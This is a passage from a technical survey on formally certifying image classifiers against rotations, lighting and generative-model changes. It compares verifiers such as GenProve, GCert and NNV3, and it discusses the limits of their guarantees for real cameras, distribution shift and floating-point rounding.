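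From then on, interval arithmetic carries the box through the layers. Two corners describe a box, however many segments it replaced, and later layers cannot split it. But the box can grow much larger than the set of values it represents. The result is exact if the tool never makes a box, and the method reduces to interval bound propagation if the tool boxes the whole segment at the start. The tool starts with settings that are usually precise enough and moves to coarser ones only when the graphics processor runs out of memory.

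Boxes also work when the aim is to bound a fraction. Each piece carries a weight equal to its share of the original segment, and it keeps this weight however much a layer stretches it. When the tool merges pieces into a box, it adds up their weights. At the end,

- the lower bound is the weight of the exact segments, or parts of them, that satisfy the property, plus the weight of all boxes that lie entirely inside the permitted region;
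- the upper bound also includes the boxes that lie partly inside it.

The gap between the two bounds is therefore the total weight of the undecided boxes.

In the two-ReLU example, each piece has weight 1/3. Suppose the tool merges the last two pieces into one box. Both outputs then range from 0 to 2, so the score could be anything from −1.5 to 2.5 and the box is undecided. Only the first piece certainly satisfies the property, so the bounds on the fraction are 1/3 and 1. If the tool had instead put just the first piece in a box, the score there would be at least 0.5, and the whole box would count as correct. A box that doesn't cross the decision boundary doesn't loosen the bounds, so both would equal the exact answer, 2/3.

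These bounds are deterministic, unlike an estimate from random points on the segment. However, they assume exact arithmetic, and the paper describes no protection against rounding errors.

### Faces from CelebA

Mirman and colleagues tested the tool on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled with the 40 attributes. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the detector 24,676. They took 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person with the same attributes, and bounded the average fraction of the path on which the detector's answers stayed the same. The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute.

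The other methods did much worse. A fast verifier based on convex relaxations proved nothing, and exact propagation often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics processor. Random sampling at 99.99% confidence often hit the 60-second time limit.

The comparison is harsher on sampling than it needs to be. The researchers required an interval narrower than 0.002, chosen to match their own tool's best result, and counted every timeout as an interval from 0 to 1. By a standard approximation, reaching that target takes about 3.8 million samples if an attribute stays the same on half the path, but only about 5,000 if it never changes. After 38,000 samples, even the difficult case would have an interval about 0.02 wide. Sampling is good enough for a rough figure, and it works with any network. GenProve has a clearer advantage when an attribute never changes, because it can prove this and no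 number of samples can.

More precise convex relaxations needed too much memory for the CelebA networks, so the researchers compared them with GenProve on smaller networks trained on MNIST. Two such methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, again proved nothing. Exact propagation succeeded on all 100 pairs but took more than twice as long as GenProve. The paper reports no test in which the convex methods could split the segment, although splitting had enabled similar methods to verify networks against rotations.

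The measure also doesn't show whether the detector is correct, because it compares the detector's answers along the path with its answer at the start of the path, not with the truth. For example, a detector that never reports baldness would be rated perfectly consistent on that attribute.

For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues used one photograph and its mirror image, and trained and compared four autoencoders. In this test, they also required the attributes to be correct. Even with the worst autoencoder, they proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed correct at every point between the two encodings. The bounds on the average fraction of the path where an attribute was correct were less than 0.000003 apart and took 30 to 50 seconds to compute.

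The attributes that failed did change somewhere along the path. On an exact segment, a failure occurs at a specific α, and anyone can decode that point and look at the face. This improves on the relaxations used for rotations and changes of viewpoint, where a counterexample may be an image that no parameter produces.

In another test, the researchers computed a "moustache direction" in latent space from 80,000 training images and moved one face along it to add a moustache. For 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", they proved that the detector's answer never changed. For "no beard", the answer stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These bounds are tight, but they don't show whether the change is an error. The decoder may have drawn some beard along with the moustache, in which case the changed answer is correct.

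### GCert: training the generator for certification

A straight line in latent space need not correspond to a single clean change. Nothing in ordinary training prevents a face from getting older as it turns, or a small step from causing a sudden jump in the image. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduced GCert, which tries to prevent both problems by training the generator with extra constraints. It describes many kinds of change as directions in latent space and asks for two properties. Independence means that moving along one direction makes one kind of change and leaves the others alone. Continuity means that the image changes gradually along the way. (Conditional training, in which the model also receives labels, can likewise tie single latent dimensions to particular features, as Hanspal (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks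 Against LVM Based Specifications*, notes.)

With such a generator, a range of changes along one direction is again a segment in latent space. If the generator and the classifier are piecewise linear, exact propagation can determine whether the label stays the same along the segment, without relaxation.

Rotation is a useful test because it has a formula and DeepG can bound the same kind of change. GCert's pixel bounds were almost 40% tighter than DeepG's, with a gap of 0.075 compared with 0.120. GCert took 0.16 seconds per image, and DeepG took 2.12 seconds.

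The two gaps, however, are for different sets of images. Balunović and colleagues prove that DeepG's bounds contain every image that the rotation formula and bilinear interpolation produce. GCert's set is exact for the images its generator produces, so its gap can be smaller just because the generator produces a narrower range of images, and it would be zero if the generator ignored the angle.

The one-row image shows how this can go wrong. Its true shifted versions are (0, 1 − t, t, 0). Suppose a generator has learned to draw (0, 0.9 − 0.8t, 0.1 + 0.8t, 0) instead. Every image it draws is a genuine shifted image, so the error is hard to see, but each middle pixel ranges only from 0.1 to 0.9, which is 20% narrower than the true range. The generator never draws shifts below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a network that fails only on those shifts would still receive a certificate for the whole range.

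A fair comparison would widen GCert's bounds by the largest difference between the generated image and the true rotation at any angle. An error of 0.0225 in either direction would add 0.045 to the gap and cancel GCert's advantage. That error is less than six brightness levels out of 255, and roughly half the typical pixel error of the splat models that Ji and colleagues verified.

The difference in speed is also little help in comparing the two methods, because GCert ran on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU. Cohen and colleagues have since moved DeepG's approach to GPUs with Super-DeepG. In their fastest rotation test, it certified MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction in 0.13 seconds per image, including the time to verify the network. The images and ranges may not match GCert's, but GCert's 13-fold speed advantage over DeepG on a CPU is no longer a reason to replace the rotation formula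 with a generator. GCert also needs a trained generator before it can certify anything.

The case for using a generator is stronger for changes that have no formula, such as opening or closing the eyes. But that also leaves no formula to check the generator against. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which uses generative models in the same way, acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the model. It argues that failed proofs help to correct this, because a person can examine the counterexample and judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This can reveal images that the generator renders badly but not images that it never produces, and a successful proof gives no counterexample to examine.

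## Learned models of weather, style and other real-world variation

A generative model can learn how fog changes an image, even though no formula describes the change, by training on many pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene in clear weather and in fog. Pairs left out of training can then be used to check the model against real foggy images. Wong and Kolter (2020) developed this approach in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* and proposed two conditions for judging the result.

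### Learning a set of changes from pairs

Their generator g takes an original image x and a latent point z and returns a changed version of x. The learned set of changed images is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

which is everything the generator produces from a ball of radius ε in latent space. GenProve certifies a segment between two encodings, whereas this ball can have many dimensions.

Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks trained together. The encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a normal distribution over latent points. The decoder, which becomes g, takes the original image and a point drawn from that distribution, and is trained to reproduce the changed image. Because the decoder already has the original, the latent point only has to describe the change. The prior network takes only the original and outputs another distribution,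 and the training loss penalises any difference between this distribution and the encoder's. After training, Wong and Kolter centre the ball on the prior network's mean and scale it by the prior network's standard deviations.

The first condition is that the set comes close to the real changed images. For a real pair, some point in the ball must produce an image within a small distance δ of the changed one. To measure the error, one searches the ball for the closest image, for example by gradient descent. The search may miss the best point, so the true error can be smaller than the measured one.

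The second condition is that real changes are likely under the model, so typical members of the set resemble them. To measure this, one draws random points from the ball and averages their errors. A set containing every possible image would meet the first condition perfectly but not the second.

Wong and Kolter prove that a low enough training loss implies both conditions. The main step for the first is short. Suppose the decoder's squared error, averaged over a normal distribution of latent points, is δ. Take the ball around the centre that holds 90% of the probability. Some point in it must have an error of at most δ/0.9, because otherwise the points in the ball would by themselves push the average above δ. The rest of the proof carries this from the encoder's distribution to the prior network's. The theorem applies to pairs on which the loss is low, so the errors on new images still have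 to come from measurement. These are the averages on test images:

| Data and changes | Error of the closest image found | Average error of random images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation, translation and skew | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10: 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Photographed scenes under 25 lighting conditions | 0.006 | 0.049 |

If the CIFAR-10 figure is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical pixel is off by about 0.07, more than twice the size of the noise in the usual CIFAR-10 robustness tests.

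An average error can also hide failures on the images that matter most. The faulty generator from the discussion of GCert draws (0, 0.9 − 0.8t, 0.1 + 0.8t, 0), while the true shifted images are (0, 1 − t, t, 0). It can match every shift between 0.1 and 0.9 exactly, but its closest match to the true image at t = 0 is (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0), with a mean squared error of 0.005. Averaged over all shifts, the error is only about 0.0003, so the missing shifts would be easy to overlook.

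The radius ε also affects how much variation is covered. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter tested radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which correspond to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent encodings. Even the largest ball therefore leaves out a quarter of the encodings, although points inside it may produce images similar to those left out.

They used the ball mainly for training. A classifier trained on the worst images an attack could find in the ball kept 55.6% accuracy under attack at the largest radius, compared with 17.8% for one trained directly on the corrupted images. It also did better on three kinds of corruption absent from training, with 89.9% accuracy compared with 85.0%.

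To obtain certificates, Wong and Kolter applied randomized smoothing to the latent points. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also uses latent smoothing, for classifiers that first detect named concepts and then predict a label from them. In both cases, the certificates cover only images that the generator can produce.

### Joining the generator to the classifier

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the smoothing with a deterministic proof. They place a generator like Wong and Kolter's in front of the classifier and treat the two as one network whose input is z. They then try to prove that the label stays correct for every z within a radius δ.

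The generator's last layer is hard to verify. Most image generators end with an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. It is applied to every pixel value in the image, 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Exact propagation along a segment cannot handle these functions because it requires piecewise-linear layers. Linear bounds can, but they leave a gap around the curve. With a ReLU, a verifier can close such a gap by considering two cases, in each of which the function is exactly linear. A sigmoid isn't linear on any interval, so earlier verifiers had no way to continue when the gap made a proof fail.

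Wu and colleagues use the failed proof to decide where to tighten the bounds. Suppose the input to one sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The lower bound is a straight line rising from 0.5 to 0.982 over that range. The solver reports a counterexample in which the input is 2 and the pixel is 0.75. This value satisfies the bound because the line's height at 2 is 0.741. The true sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, however, so the counterexample is spurious. The program then replaces the line with two segments, one rising from 0.5 to 0.881 at an input of 2 and the other from there to 0.982. This rules out the false pixel value, and the solver runs again.

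Each such bend gives the solver two more cases to consider, one on each side. When Wu and colleagues put detailed bounds on every sigmoid from the start, the method ran much more slowly. They instead add at most 30 bounds after the first failure and double that limit each round. A counterexample that is consistent with every sigmoid is real, meaning that some latent point in the ball produces an image the classifier gets wrong.

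The experiments covered ten combinations of a generator and a classifier, with shearing on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement came from adding Marabou, an existing verifier that considers the ReLU cases separately, which raised the average certified radius by 25% to 41% over linear bounds alone. Refining the sigmoids raised it by another 5% to 13% but took longer. On the first MNIST combination, the average radius went from 0.104 to 0.139 with Marabou and then to 0.157 with refinement, and this last step increased the time from 8 to 84 seconds.

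The next table shows how many images were certified within 20 minutes each, out of the first 100 that an ordinarily trained classifier labels correctly.

| Dataset and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shearing | 76 | 4 | 0 |
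| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are small. They are measured in standard deviations of the latent distribution, so even with a single latent dimension, a ball of radius 0.1 contains only about 8% of the points drawn from it, and one of radius 0.5 contains about 38%. With more dimensions, the share is lower. The ball is also centered on the middle of the distribution, so the 84 certificates for fog cover slight variations around a typical amount of fog and need not include the clear image or thick fog.

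The rows are also not comparable with each other, because the same latent distance may correspond to a large rotation but only a slight blur. For rotation, DeepG gives a certificate in degrees, which is far easier to interpret.

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of training an MNIST classifier against shearing, using 500 correctly classified images per classifier. At a radius of 0.1, they certified 62.4% of the images after ordinary training, 73.8% after PGD training and 86.6% after training with a generative model of shearing. That last result has a weakness if the same generator supplies both the training images and the certified set, because both then omit any shear the generator cannot produce.

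A fourth classifier, trained to rely on features that stay useful across environments, was 78.7% accurate on generated images, close to the PGD classifier's 79.5%, but its certified rate was only 37.0%. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is much less robust. It may also just be harder to verify, as DeepG's networks were for the Fast Geometric Verifier.

All these certificates assume that the ball contains an image close to what the real change would have produced. Wu and colleagues support this assumption with sample images and Wong and Kolter's theorems, but they acknowledge that the theorems' assumptions may not hold in practice. They suggest that people also inspect the generated changes.

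### Verifying from the middle of the network

As with GenProve, a better decoder makes the generated images more realistic but makes the proof harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio remove the decoder from the proof. They split the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and later layers, which turn the features into a label. They then attach an encoding head, a small network that maps the features to a latent space and can be run backwards without loss.

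The verifier starts with a set in this latent space, runs the encoding head backwards to get a set of features, and passes those through the later layers. A decoder is still needed to train the latent space and to turn counterexamples into pictures, but its quality no longer affects the verification result. If the early layers give two images identical features, the classifier gives both the same label, so working with features instead of images discards no information that affects the label.

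The saving was large in Hanspal and Lomuscio's test on 100 CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels, which checked whether a gender classifier's answer stays the same between the encodings of a face and its mirror image. "Activations" are the nonlinear units that the verifier must bound.

| Method | Activations | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
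| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head, late in the network | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head, earlier in the network | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

With encoding heads, they also proved 92 to 96 of 100 such properties for ResNet18 classifiers of faces, traffic signs and 3D objects. The methods in the table certify different sets, so the encoding head's higher proof counts don't show that it is the more powerful verifier. The decoder methods test the classifier on decoded images, and some of their counterexamples may result from poor images, while the encoding-head method tests it on lists of features, some of which may not correspond to any image.

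Here the certificate assumes that the latent set, a segment between the encodings of two images, also contains the encodings of the real images in between. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this by rendering objects in intermediate poses and measuring how far their encodings were from the segment. The distances were mostly much smaller than in an untrained latent space, but they weren't zero, so the certificate doesn't strictly cover a real intermediate pose whose encoding lies just off the segment.

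When the researchers let all 32 latent dimensions vary at once within a box around an image's encoding, they could verify a half-width of at most 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the images tested. They did much better when they varied a single dimension that they had trained to represent one attribute or pose. For many images, nearly the whole range of such a dimension was safe.

Counterexamples also need to be checked, because the decoder only approximately reverses the encoding. After decoding, 34% of the counterexamples for faces and 85% of those for traffic signs still fooled the full classifier. A short gradient search from each one that failed raised the shares to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs.

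### Aircraft and cars that see generated images

An image generator can also replace the camera in a control loop, without the scene model that a renderer would need. Katz, Corso and colleagues did this for an aircraft taxiing along a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained the generator as a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centreline, plus random noise that represents all other variation in the image. The generator and controller together form a single network that maps the aircraft's state to a steering command, so existing closed-loop verification tools can analyse it. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre.

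The proof covers the images the generator produces from a limited range of noise. To assess coverage, Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could reproduce the images it was trained on. This test can reveal kinds of image the generator failed to learn, but it cannot show how well the generator covers new images.

Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened the analysis by bounding the generator, controller and dynamics together, over several steps at once. They also introduced an emergency-braking task. In its greyscale version, 38% of the possible states remained undecided.

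Nobody knows which weather or lighting a noise value of 0.7 stands for, so there is no principled way to choose the range. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that verifiers therefore use wide ranges, which include far more images than the camera would ever record. Their generator takes no noise as input and produces exactly one image per state. They train it to be most accurate on the pixels that influence the controller, and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. In four simulated tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

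With only one image per state, however, the model cannot represent variation such as a shadow or a wet road. Akinwande and colleagues keep this variation and give each latent variable a physical meaning, such as the lighting. They record these quantities while collecting simulated images and train the generator to use them, so a box of latent values corresponds to a specified range of conditions. The generator is small, and current verifiers can bound all its layers, including the S-shaped output function. On held-out simulated frames, it was more accurate than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters.

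They also improved the search for proofs and counterexamples. Using the GAN from the earlier work, they found one or the other for every state in the greyscale braking task. With their own generator, they did so for over 80% of the states in the colour version, for which nobody had previously reported results. A condition missing from the list of latent quantities still doesn't vary, but an engineer can at least see that it is missing because the quantities are named.

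### Putting a number on coverage

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, write the condition on the generator as a formula. For every state s and every environment ω, some latent point z must satisfy

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε,

where h is the real camera and g is the generator. If this holds, and the verifier also allows every image within ε of a generated one, then a proof for the generator is a proof for the real camera. This is the worst-case version of Wong and Kolter's first condition.

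The rest of the guarantee is probabilistic. Ma and colleagues verify a random sample of starting states, covering all latent points for each, and infer the share of all starting states that are safe. With 2,000 sampled states, the share guaranteed at 95% confidence is about three percentage points below the share verified in the sample.

They tested the condition on separate test images by searching for the latent point that best reproduces each one. One of their four settings was a real miniature city, where a small car with a front camera drives around. They hand-labelled 400 photographs from it and used them to adapt a generator trained in a driving simulator. This experiment comes closest to testing coverage on held-out real images. In all four settings, the error fell quickly as the number of latent dimensions grew.

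The reported error is an average, but the formula needs a limit that holds for every state and environment. Even the largest error on the test images could be below that limit, because errors could be larger in conditions that nobody photographed. The images were also tiny, at 8 by 16 pixels for the three driving and taxiing tasks and 64 by 64 for a drone.

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it to form an image, can produce far more realistic pictures than these generators. But they usually run a large network many times, and a verifier would have to compute bounds through every run. Ma and colleagues tried a version that removes the noise in one pass. On the taxiing task, the controllers trained with it earned lower rewards and had weaker safety guarantees than those trained with a GAN.

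For now, diffusion models are more useful for testing than for verification. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses them to apply changes such as snow or a cartoon style to images at gradually increasing strength, then measures how classifiers' accuracy falls. On about 12,000 such images, accuracy dropped by 7 percentage points for a standard vision transformer, 5 for one that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and 10.6 for a classifier built from a diffusion model.

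## What a transformation certificate says about real images

A certificate for rotation, brightness or camera motion proves one statement about one stored image x₀:

for every κ in the range B, the network f gives the image T(x₀, κ) the label y.

T is the complete procedure for producing the pixels, including the formula for source positions, the interpolation rule, the padding and any clipping. A different interpolation or padding rule changes T and requires a separate proof. If a method uses a generative model, T is the generator. With randomized smoothing, f is a vote over the network's predictions on randomly perturbed inputs, and the statement has a small chance of being false.

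Safety in use also depends on how the network handles new scenes, real cameras and several changes at once, whether its answers are correct, and how rounding errors in the computer affect them, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### From test images to new ones

A certified rate is measured on a sample of images. In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) proved for pixel balls that the certified rate over a whole source of images is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who stays inside the ball. The same argument applies to transformations. If an image has a certificate and the certified label is correct, the network classifies it correctly at every angle in the certified range. Averaged over all images from the source, accuracy on images rotated within that range therefore cannot fall below the certified rate.

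Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, relates the share of sampled images that have certificates to the share across the whole source. If 86 of 100 randomly drawn images have certificates, the true rate is at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. With 10,000 images, the margin of error shrinks from 12 percentage points to 1.2, so the 94.2% that Yang and colleagues certified for MNIST rotations supports a claim of at least about 93%.

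This bound is an average over images and applies to one trained network. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For pixel changes of up to 0.007, the certified rate averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. A certificate for one network therefore gives little information about the next version, even if the developer changes only the seed. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points.

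Their other finding is weaker. They split 100 test images into two halves and checked whether the networks with the highest certified rates on one half also did best on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on photographs of Mars that may show frost. At most noise levels, the certified rates of the ten Mars networks had a standard deviation of only 5 to 6 points. Chance alone can produce a spread of about 5 points in a test on 100 images, so there may have been few real differences between those networks. The result is still a good reason not to report the best network's certified rate on the same images used to select it.

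### Images from a different source

Hoeffding's inequality no longer helps when the new images come from a different source. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), gives figures for traffic-sign networks trained on German photographs. One network labels 96.5% of German test images correctly, 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones. The foreign tests include only classes that also exist in the German data, so unknown signs do not explain the drop. It may come from differences in cameras, streets and sign designs, which a certificate for rotations of German photographs does not cover.

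Networks that resist artificial changes might still cope better with natural ones. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich made this easier to study with a benchmark of 15 artificial corruptions of ImageNet photographs, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. A year later, Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that models robust to artificial changes often had little or no added robustness to natural differences between datasets. Training on larger and more varied data was the main approach that helped, though not consistently.

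Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic and list better behaviour on unfamiliar data among the benefits of robustness to pixel changes. They support this with two citations rather than an experiment, and one of the cited works is about detecting unfamiliar images, not classifying them correctly. Wong and Kolter's training on a learned set of changes did help with corruptions absent from training, but those corruptions were also artificial. The evidence does not justify using a certified rate for rotations to predict accuracy in a new country or season.

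### From a rotated file to a turned camera

Rotating a stored image rearranges numbers the camera has already recorded, whereas a turned camera records the scene again. A camera pixel roughly averages the light that falls on its square, so information about where the light fell within the square is lost, and no interpolation rule can recover it.

For example, suppose a camera with a row of six pixels photographs a black scene with two white lines, each half a pixel wide. One line is centered in the second pixel, and the other fills the right half of the fifth. The camera records (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0). If the scene moves right by a quarter of a pixel, the first line stays inside its pixel, but half of the second line crosses into the sixth pixel. The camera now records (0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25).

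Bilinear interpolation changes both lines in the same way. A shift of t gives (0, 0.5 − 0.5t, 0.5t, 0, 0.5 − 0.5t, 0.5t), and no value of t matches the new photograph. The closest match is off by 0.125 in four pixels, or about 32 brightness levels out of 255. Lenses blur fine detail, which reduces this error, but real cameras also add noise, adjust the exposure and compress the file.

A certificate would cover the photographs if each one were within ε of some transformed image at every pixel and the verifier allowed for that error too. Ma and colleagues set this kind of condition for image generators. Someone with a camera on a precise mount could measure ε for sample scenes, but those measurements would not prove a limit for all scenes. The Euclidean error in the example is 0.25, five times the allowance in Li and colleagues' ImageNet certificates.

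The problem does not arise when software rotates the image, as when a scanning program straightens a page before a network reads it. If the verifier and the program use the same T, the certificate covers exactly the images the network will receive, apart from rounding.

### From one change to many

Separate certificates for rotation and brightness do not guarantee that a network withstands both changes together. Suppose the score is 1 − 0.7a − 0.7b, where a and b are the amounts of rotation and brightness change, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Either change alone leaves a score of at least 0.3, but together they can lower it to −0.4. The effect also appears in real networks. Li and colleagues' attack on an ordinary ImageNet network did far more damage with rotation and brightness changes together than with rotation alone.

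Even a combination of rotation, scaling and shearing moves every pixel according to one simple rule, whereas bending a road sign or crumpling a page moves different parts of the picture differently. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues give every pixel its own displacement in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020). No pixel moves by more than δ pixels horizontally or vertically, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in either direction. If γ is 0, only translations are possible. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 1,568 displacement parameters, far too many for input splitting.

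With no limit on γ, each pixel moves independently of the others. For greyscale images, interval bounds on the pixel values then describe the set of transformed images exactly, although they were far too loose for a rotation. But many of these images look ragged and unnatural. To restrict the set to smooth deformations, Ruoss and colleagues bound each pixel's value between two planes that depend on its displacement, then add the limits on neighbouring displacements to a linear program.

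In their example, two neighbouring pixels have horizontal displacements v and w, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and the score is at least 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v. If v and w vary independently, this bound can be as low as −0.125. If they differ by at most 0.25, it is never below 0.0625, which proves the property.

The table gives certified rates on 100 random test images per dataset. DeepPoly is the fast verifier, and the solver uses mixed-integer linear programming with a limit of five minutes per image.

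| δ | γ | MNIST, DeepPoly (%) | MNIST, solver (%) | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly (%) | CIFAR-10, solver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no limit | 51 | 97 | 51 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78 | 98 | 53 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 91 | 99 | 57 | 70 |
| 0.5 | no limit | 0 | 76 | 29 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 | 85 | 30 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 32 | 88 | 31 | 47 |

These displacements are small. A rotation of about 2° moves the corner of an MNIST image by half a pixel in one direction, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.04. The rows with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 therefore include rotations of up to about 2°, except for pixels that would cross the border, which the method excludes. DeepG certified most MNIST images for rotations of up to 30°. It used a different network and verifier, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much easier the problem becomes when one angle controls every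 pixel. A certificate for 30° of rotation also doesn't cover images whose parts move independently.

Smoothness constraints also make verification slower. On a CIFAR-10 residual network with 108,000 neurons and δ = 0.4, limiting γ to 0.1 raised DeepPoly's certified rate from 72% to 76% and its time from 77 to 394 seconds per image. With the solver, the rate rose from 87% to 89% and the time from 446 to 1,168 seconds.

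### From a constant label to a correct one

Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, so a certificate shows that the label is constant, not that it is correct. A certificate can even hold around an image that an attacker has already altered, and then it proves that the wrong label is stable.

Most of the certified rates in earlier sections count only correctly classified images, which researchers can identify because the test images have labels. The images a deployed system receives have no labels, so a certificate can show that the system's answer would stay the same if the camera tilted by 5°, but not that the answer is right.

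The correct label can also change within the range. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and an arrow on a road sign means something else after a quarter turn. Mangal and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true label stays constant in the ball around each image. They defend this as realistic for small pixel changes, and it is as reasonable for a rotation of 5°. For wide ranges, large brightness changes or movement towards an object, someone has to check the assumption, because otherwise a network that correctly changes its answer would count as fragile.

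### From real numbers to a running program

Most verifiers model networks as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers round. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, warned that rounding in either the verifier or the network can invalidate a guarantee. The order of operations also matters. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and every verifier they tested wrongly approved at least one of them.

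Those networks were built maliciously, and ordinary networks are less sensitive. Still, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the results both exactly and with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of results counted as incorrect rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV. Each tool solved more than a thousand problems, so only a small share were this close to the boundary.

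One response is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the idealised network, but so far this works poorly. In tests from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), software verifiers had 15 minutes per problem. Most of their verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. One tool, CBMC, reached 492 definite verdicts, of which nearly a quarter were false alarms. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) takes a narrower approach and proves that the certifier's own code is correct, including its rounding. The proof covers a simple class of ReLU networks and small changes to the input, but not rounding inside the network.

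Saving a transformed image to a file can change its pixels more than arithmetic error does. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, rounding to 256 levels changes a pixel by up to 0.002, tens of thousands of times the rounding error of single precision. A certificate for the exact rotated images does not necessarily cover the rounded ones, but the verifier can cover them by allowing pixel noise of 0.002.

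Developers also round a network's weights to make it smaller. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a new version of NNV that can verify a network while its weights vary within intervals. They let the weights in one layer of an MNIST network vary by 0.2% of their range, which corresponds to rounding to 8 bits, and proved that 69 of 100 images kept their labels. An earlier method proved this for 13. NNV3 does not yet model the fixed-point arithmetic that rounded networks often use.

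### What standard tools can express

In at least four of the 25 benchmarks in the 2025 competition, a few parameters control the image. MetaRoom covers tiny camera movements. In another, a generator shears digits and passes them to an MNIST classifier. In a third, a generator draws a car at a chosen distance, using four other inputs for the surroundings, and a second network has to estimate the distance. The fourth combines the runway image generator of Katz, Corso and colleagues with its steering controller. Most of the other image benchmarks concern pixel noise.

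This is partly because the competition's format for writing properties has no sines or cosines. Researchers who want to pose a rotation problem must either convert the rotation to pixel limits beforehand or build it into the network as extra layers. α,β-CROWN can bound trigonometric layers, but Mohapatra and colleagues' experience with Semantify-NN suggests the bounds would be loose without special treatment of interpolation.

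NNV3 adds video, graphs and fairness to the properties that NNV can verify, but its feature list includes no geometric or lighting transformations. It represents sets in the form c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear constraints on the coefficients α. A brightness change without clipping fits this form exactly, with the original image as c and an all-white image as v₁. Because rotation doesn't fit, a user would first have to enclose the rotated images in a set of this form, using a tool such as DeepG.

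For networks too large to bound, NNV3 offers a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on sample inputs and constructs a set of outputs. With 99.9% confidence in the sampling, this set contains the output for a new input drawn the same way with probability at least 99.9%. In the reported test, each property required 9,230 calibration samples and about two minutes. For rotations, such a guarantee would apply to a randomly chosen angle and could hold even if the network fails on a narrow interval of angles.

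### Whether the certificates are worth having

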